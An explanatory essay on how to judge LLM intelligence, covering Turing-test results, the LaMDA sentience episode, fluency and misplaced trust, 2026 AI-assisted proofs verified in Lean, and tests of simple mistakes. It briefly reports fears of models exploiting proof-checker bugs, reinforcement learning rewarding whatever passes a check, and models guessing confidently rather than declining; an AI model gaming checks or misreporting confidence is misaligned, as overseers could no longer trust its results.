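Judges took ELIZA for a person more often than they did GPT-3.5 in 2023, and slightly more often than they did GPT-4o in 2025, when GPT-4o had no persona and was taken for a person 21% of the time. Both models can write an essay or a working program, which ELIZA cannot. Some of the 2023 judges said ELIZA was too bad to be a modern AI, so they thought it was a person being difficult. They were comparing their partner with their idea of a chatbot, so a polite, well-organised answer made the partner seem more like a machine.

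Two studies from 2026 varied the setting. One of them, *Cultural Competence in Context*, preregistered the prediction that Finnish language and culture would trip a model up. Over 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times, and undecided three times. That looks like guessing, but with so few games it is also compatible with judges who would be right two-thirds of the time in the long run.

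Machines were easier to detect when they spoke than when they typed. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested systems that hold spoken conversations, and none passed for human more than 38% of the time in English or Chinese. Listeners recognised real speakers as human in 87% of English cases and 70% of Chinese ones. Typed conversation removes voice, timing and hesitation, leaving only text, the medium in which LLMs have had the most training.

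### Believing what a chatbot writes about itself

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, spent part of 2022 checking whether the company's chatbot LaMDA produced hateful language. He came to believe it was sentient, or able to feel. That June he published a transcript in which LaMDA called itself a person and described a deep fear of being turned off. Google replied that its specialists had reviewed the evidence and found that it did not support the claim. The company put Lemoine on leave and later dismissed him, saying he had broken its confidentiality rules.

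Lemoine told *The Washington Post*, "I know a person when I talk to it," but his transcript shows why talking to LaMDA was a poor test. He told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. LaMDA agreed, as a program trained to continue a conversation in a fitting way would do whether or not it felt anything. When a *Post* reporter asked whether it thought of itself as a person, LaMDA answered that it didn't. Lemoine said this was because the reporter had treated it like a robot. But if both answers followed the questioner's expectations, neither is evidence about LaMDA's feelings. Soon afterwards the writer Janelle Shane interviewed GPT-3 as a squirrel, and it described the excitement of a squirrel's life just as fluently.

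Lemoine's confidence was unusual, but milder versions of his view are common. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 American adults to rate how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, and 67% gave it more than the lowest rating. A rating just above the minimum may express little more than doubt, so this doesn't show that 67% believed ChatGPT was conscious. People who used ChatGPT more often gave higher ratings. Extended use may give people the impression that a chatbot has a mind, as it seems to have done for ELIZA's users, or people who already see a mind in chatbots may enjoy using them more. A survey taken once can't separate these explanations.

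### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

Fluency also affects how much people trust an answer. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed participants questions with an LLM's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the extra text did not make the answers more accurate or help participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

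The researchers then rewrote the explanations to match the model's own probabilities, using phrases such as "I am not sure" when the probabilities were low. The participants' estimates improved, so the probabilities contained useful information about the model's reliability that its usual prose did not convey. Developers can correct this fault in the writing, but training on human ratings, which favours long answers, works against this.

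A coherent explanation does not always give the real reason for a success. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had LLMs choose settings for a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) and for training a neural network. He scored their actions and explanations separately. Where the real causes were hard to observe, actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than explanations were right. Where the causes were easy to observe, explanations were right 30 points more often than actions succeeded. The explanations were equally coherent in both cases, so a reader could not have told from the prose whether the action or the explanation had failed.

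Two tasks are a narrow basis for a general rule, and the uncertainty around the combined 61-point difference is large, but Chacón Sartori offers a plausible reason to expect the same elsewhere. Philosophers distinguish explanations that are "lovely", meaning elegant and satisfying, from ones that are likely to be true, and developers train LLMs to write what people find compelling. People have similar trouble judging one another. A surgeon who explains an operation clearly and confidently may still be bad at surgery, so patients do better to ask about results.

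### What the public thinks chatbots do

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked US adults what an AI like ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question. Of those surveyed, 45% thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, 28% thought it predicts which words come next, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten replies.

About two thirds of the public, then, picture something like Block's table of conversations or an enlarged ELIZA. They are more likely to trust the machine too much than to credit it with too much thought, because a database that holds the exact answer doesn't have to guess, whereas an LLM can produce a false date in the same tone as a true one.

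People can apparently be impressed by LLMs even if they have a low opinion of the mechanism. In a January 2025 survey by Elon University, 49% of Americans who used LLMs said the models were smarter than they were, and about half of those said "a lot smarter". The two surveys had different participants, so they don't show how many people hold both views. Calling a model "smarter" is also weak evidence that people see a mind in it, because they might say the same of a reference work and mean only that it contains more facts than they know.

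### The opposite mistake

People can also underrate a machine's work, especially when they know where it came from. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) gave more than 1,600 people a mixture of poems by well-known poets and imitations by ChatGPT. Participants correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or ChatGPT 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, other participants rated the poems. Those who weren't told who wrote them preferred ChatGPT's. Those who believed a poem was by AI rated it lower than those who believed it was by a human, regardless of who wrote it.

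Porter and Machery suggest that ChatGPT's poems were easier to understand, and that readers mistook the difficulty of human-written poems for machine incoherence. If that is right, readers treated fluency as a sign of quality and difficulty as a sign of AI, and neither sign was reliable.

Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) found a similar effect in personal conversation. People who described a problem in their lives felt more "heard" by replies from AI than by replies from other people, but labeling a reply as AI-written reduced the feeling. The reduction may be reasonable, because people who feel heard usually believe that somebody has listened, and the label gives them reason to doubt that. One could also call it prejudice, since the words were the same. The label is a much worse reason to give a proof or a translation a lower rating, because the quality of such work doesn't depend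 on whether anybody cared about it.

Awkward prose can hide a model's ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained to reason using only rewards for correct answers and a fixed layout. During training, its success rate on a set of AIME math competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its written reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. When DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, the text became easier to follow but the results got slightly worse, so someone judging by style would have preferred the weaker model.

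Writing style also influenced judgments in the 2025 Turing test, where GPT-4o lost to ELIZA. Judges identified GPT-4o as a machine by its tidy, helpful paragraphs, and its other abilities could not help it in that test.

### What fluency is evidence of

Fluent text is excellent evidence of fluency, but only partial evidence of intelligence. Someone who chats for an hour in perfect Italian can't be faking fluency, because speaking like that is what being fluent means. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* describes admirers of the Turing test who think intelligence works the same way, so that anyone who shows all the signs of it has it. Even if they are right, an hour of good Italian shows only some of those signs, and leaves open whether the speaker can do other things, such as their taxes.

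Fluency also rules out the simplest explanations of how LLMs work, since no n-gram model could stay on one subject as GPT-2 did in 2019. It is of little use for comparing current models, because all of them can stay on one subject.

Training can make fluent writing weaker evidence of ability, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 50 of 100 systems can solve hard new problems, and that 45 of those 50 write fluently, compared with 5 of the others. A fluent system then has a 90% chance of being able to solve such problems (45 out of 50). Developers then train every system to write well, and the number of fluent systems rises to 49 in the able group and 48 in the other. The chance falls to about 51% (49 out of 97), barely above the 50% for a system picked at random. Fluency is now almost useless as evidence of ability, even though the systems are as able as before.

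Qualities such as grammar, tone, length and confidence lose the most value as evidence of intelligence, because developers can improve them without making an answer more correct. Text is stronger evidence when its content is hard to get right by accident. A long story in which each character knows only what that character has seen is better evidence than a graceful paragraph about friendship, and an answer that anyone can check is better still.

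In 1966, Weizenbaum wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they hear, and that keeping a conversation going is not enough. He imagined a user who says he isn't married and later mentions his wife. A better program than ELIZA, Weizenbaum's chatbot, would infer that the user might be widowed, divorced or confused. ELIZA could not do this because it discarded nearly everything users typed. Current chatbots routinely make such inferences, and we learn more about them from these inferences than from their style.

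## What checked proofs and simple mistakes show

In 2026 LLMs helped settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and computers could check much of the work. In the same year, leading models miscounted coffee mugs in a picture. Neither result depends on how well a model writes, so both are better evidence of its abilities than a pleasant conversation.

### How a computer checks a proof

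Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, quotes the definition of a proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones. If the list already contains A and "if A, then B", the next line may be B. For example:

1. 12 is divisible by 4.
2. If 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even.
3. 12 is even.

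A complete proof would also derive the first two lines from axioms. Checking such a proof takes patience but no insight. Writing one takes so long that mathematicians rarely do. Instead, they write prose that persuades other experts that someone could fill in every step.

Prose can persuade experts of false claims. The mathematician Najib Idrissi, who uses LLMs heavily in research, worries about plausible passages where an extra assumption slips in or a theorem is used in a setting it doesn't cover. Idrissi (2026) writes in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* that polish can make such a gap harder to notice.

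Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Its logic differs from Hilbert's, but the principle is the same. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if Lean's rules allow it. Suppose a proof goes from "12 is divisible by 4" to "12 is divisible by 8" with the comment that this is easy to see. A tired reader might accept the step, but the kernel ignores comments and rejects it because no rule allows it.

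The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If someone writes "natural numbers" in Lean for "positive whole numbers", the statement becomes false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a statement but would reject any proof of it. A statement that is accidentally trivial is more dangerous, because it has an easy proof that Lean will accept. Lean code may also prove less than the paper it comes with. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main result.

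The kernel can also have bugs. AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, and some people feared that a model would exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent try this unless asked to. As a precaution, Lean's users run important proofs through several independently written checkers. Breitner has built one that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

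### The unit distance and Jacobian conjectures

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form a square with sides of length one, which gives four such pairs, or two equilateral triangles that share a side, which give five. Erdős conjectured that for large n, the maximum stays below n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the maximum exceeds n^1.014 for infinitely many n.

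The model found the argument on its own, but people posed the problem, checked the result and wrote the mathematics the model had learned from. According to one assessment quoted in a discussion on Slashdot (2026), the literature contained closely related ideas that the model's paper didn't cite. If a person had left them out, readers would assume that the person had never seen them, but they can't assume that about an LLM. Still, the argument was useful to human researchers, who within a week adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

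The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that use only addition and multiplication. One such rule turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²), and the rule that turns (x, y) into (x, y − x²) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a rule stretches space near each point, and for this rule it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if a rule's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another rule of this type undoes it.

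Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample in three dimensions with Claude Fable 5, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. To check it, you calculate the determinant and then confirm that the rule sends two different points to the same place, so the rule can't be undone. Terence Tao noted that this counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. You can't tell from the finished formula how much of the idea came from Alpöge and how much from Claude.

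### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million, and a standard formula estimates about 78,628. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that the error in such estimates never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to. Formally, the hypothesis is about the zeros of a function that encodes the primes.

False proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the claimed proof that Alpöge released on November 20, 2026 was different because it consisted of a four-page note and Lean code for a computer to check, with no accompanying paper. The code ran to 17 million lines, likely more than all the Lean code people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

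A day later, volunteers certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Their checks covered the weaknesses described above:

- **The statement:** Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, already contained the hypothesis, and experts had vetted the wording. Two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.
- **The code:** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
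- **The steps:** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* on separate checks run by Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo, which also succeeded. Checks of a much shorter version, about 76,000 lines long, that Anthropic staff and Claude posted on November 25 succeeded too.

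Alpöge had prepared for the problem since student days. *Re: Riemann* (Borretti, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge describes combining two very different ideas from a simplified setting and guiding the work to the right setting for the real problem. After that, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Gary Marcus (2026), a longtime critic of claims about LLMs, calls the result amazing but argues that current AI could not have done it alone, and stresses that Alpöge and Claude worked together for months. He may be right about this proof, but nobody has published an attempt by the same model without an expert, so it's hard to say how much the guidance mattered.

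### Results from a single prompt

Human guidance can't explain all of the year's mathematics. On October 6, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems. It said nearly all of them came from one AI agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model succeeded on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Within days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. Only ten results came with their prompts, so outsiders can't check whether the other prompts contained hints.

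Some of the answers might also have been in a model's training data. To prevent this, a February challenge called First Proof used ten research questions that were unlikely to appear there. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AI systems solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. For a second round in June, Abouzaid and Srivastava took ten problems from mathematicians' own research and published referees' reports on the AI solutions (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026).

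*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) gives the widest count, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, drove a wave of results in which 32 of the top 100 were resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. A problem can be mentioned often because it is famous rather than hard, but a jump this large doesn't depend on the exact ranking.

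In the same count, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release. These shares are evidence against the common suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. A counterexample can be a single object that a computer finds by trying many candidates, while a proof has to cover every case, often infinitely many.

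A more general worry was that the famous problems AI had solved happened to be easy for it. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply that, for decades beforehand, people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign to watch for.

### Easy questions, asked more than once

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published on November 24, 2026, has 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) asked each model the same questions repeatedly.

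The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The weakest model shown in the paper scored 18.6%.

Some of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ ≈ 89% of the time. The choice of questions also lowers the scores, since each group started from a question that at least one of five models from earlier in the year had gotten wrong at least once in four tries. So the test shows that some easy questions still cause trouble, but it doesn't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general.

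Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. This makes the failures weaker evidence about thinking, since a person with poor eyesight can misread a sign and still reason well.

Lists of simple questions that defeat AI go out of date quickly. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 trick questions on which nine people without special training averaged 83.7%. Its website used to state that these people had outperformed every model, including Claude Fable with 81.9%, but that claim is now crossed out.

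### Guesses and hollow definitions

People who don't know a fact can say so. In autumn 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured how often models answer incorrectly when they could have declined. Of the questions that GPT-6.2 Astra failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% instead of declining. The rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

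A low rate alone doesn't make a model good, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. The models also ran at different effort settings. But all four produce text one token at a time, so frequent guessing can't be an unavoidable result of next-token prediction. How often a model guesses seems to depend heavily on how developers train it to behave when it is unsure.

A model can also explain a concept correctly but fail to apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and two colleagues describe how GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but chose a word that didn't rhyme when asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem. It could then tell that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers named this kind of failure after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have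 built to impress Catherine the Great.

They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who can define a rhyme scheme can almost always recognise one, so a teacher needs to ask only a few questions. If a model misunderstands in ways no person would, correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence that it understands.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. When they then identified examples, their failure rate was 55% on a scale where 100% is chance performance, which corresponds to about 28% wrong answers on a yes-or-no question.

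Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures don't measure how often current models do this. Humanity's First Exam provides partial evidence about newer models because its groups of question variants reveal similar inconsistencies, though it doesn't test definitions. In November 2026, even the best models still solved some questions and failed close variants of them, mostly when the question included a picture.

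### Melanie Mitchell on jagged intelligence

"Jagged intelligence" is a name for this mixture of brilliant results and strange mistakes. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers who proposed the stricter test for emergence, explains it in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review. People who are good at one task are often good at similar ones. Someone who can prove theorems can also do a child's homework, for example, but the same inference is unreliable for LLMs.

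One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, since small kiwis still count. A model that treats every number as something to add or subtract takes away the five small ones and gets 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse when a problem included an irrelevant detail like this.

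Ilya Sutskever, who argued that good prediction requires understanding, agrees that there is a problem. Mitchell quotes him as saying, "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people."

Mitchell also criticises the tests that make models look good. Test questions may have leaked into the training data. This seems to have happened with GPT-4, which did very well on programming problems published before its training ended and much worse on later ones. A system can also be right for the wrong reason. One network that classified photographs of skin lesions had learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer, because doctors often measure dangerous lesions.

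In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" and recommends studying it with the methods psychologists use for babies and animals. Clever Hans, a German horse of the early 1900s, is a cautionary example from animal psychology. He seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but he was responding to tiny movements by questioners who knew when he should stop, and he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer.

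Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was picking up cues from people who knew the answers. Alpöge could guide Claude towards a promising approach, but could not signal the steps of a new proof, because nobody knew them.

### What the proofs count against

New proofs rule out copying. They also rule out simple word counts, since a proof can use a definition from thousands of lines earlier.

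Bender's view that new output is a remix is harder to refute, because the new proofs do use known techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions deeply creative. Mathematicians reuse techniques too, and Sauer repeats the common saying that they have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again.

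A more promising reply is that search and checking deserve the credit. A program can try thousands of ideas, and Lean discards the bad ones. Some of these systems do work this way. In one recent project, all 650 ideas in the first round failed, and the system used most of its 31 million output tokens looking for an approach. Reinforcement learning on checked answers also rewards models for whatever passes the check.

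But a checker can only reject bad proofs, and blind search hardly ever produces a good one. If a proof requires 100 choices with ten reasonable-looking options each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible attempts. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's October results took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, enough for perhaps a few thousand short attempts. A search that small succeeds only if the model proposes good ideas far more often than chance would. The credit belongs to a system that includes search, and often a checker and a person, but much of its success depends on the model's suggestions.

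### Whether a correct proof shows understanding

Someone can accept all of this and still deny that the model understands its proofs. Lean's kernel verifies every step of the Riemann proof, and nobody thinks the kernel understands the primes. People don't understand the proof yet either. McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes* that no one has read all 17 million lines, and quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has started a readable account with the help of several AI models. Two days after the announcement, the account was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove.

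Idrissi cares more about explaining why something is true than about settling whether it is, and a huge case-by-case proof may not provide that explanation. In his own use of LLMs up to September 2026, he saw little sign of sustained theory-building or of the ability to decide which results a paper should centre on. This is one person's experience, and he expects mathematicians to revise their practices as evidence about particular systems accumulates.

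If understanding means being able to use an idea correctly in an unfamiliar setting, Sauer's trick is good evidence of it, at least within mathematics. But no proof could be enough if understanding requires conscious experience or an intention behind each word.

### What the mistakes count against

The simple mistakes are strong evidence against the idea that an LLM has a mind like a person's. It would be very odd for a mathematician to define a rhyme scheme and then be unable to follow it. These mistakes also make it unsafe to rely on a model for an easy task just because it has done a hard one.

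Simple mistakes are weak evidence that LLMs have no intelligence at all. Some people can't recognise faces, even those of their own family, but may still be excellent at chess or law. We describe them as lacking a particular ability. Uneven performance matters more if intelligence means competence at nearly everything people can do, because a wide enough gap would then mean a system isn't intelligent.

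The mistakes give some support to the interpolation view, that LLMs become unreliable away from familiar examples. An irrelevant remark about small kiwis shouldn't matter to anyone who understands the question. But if that view is right, models should also do worst on the problems furthest from their training data, and the hardest open problems in mathematics seem far from it. A sceptic can answer that the individual steps of the proofs are familiar even if the whole is new. To test this, researchers would need to measure how far a problem is from the training data before seeing whether the model solves it.
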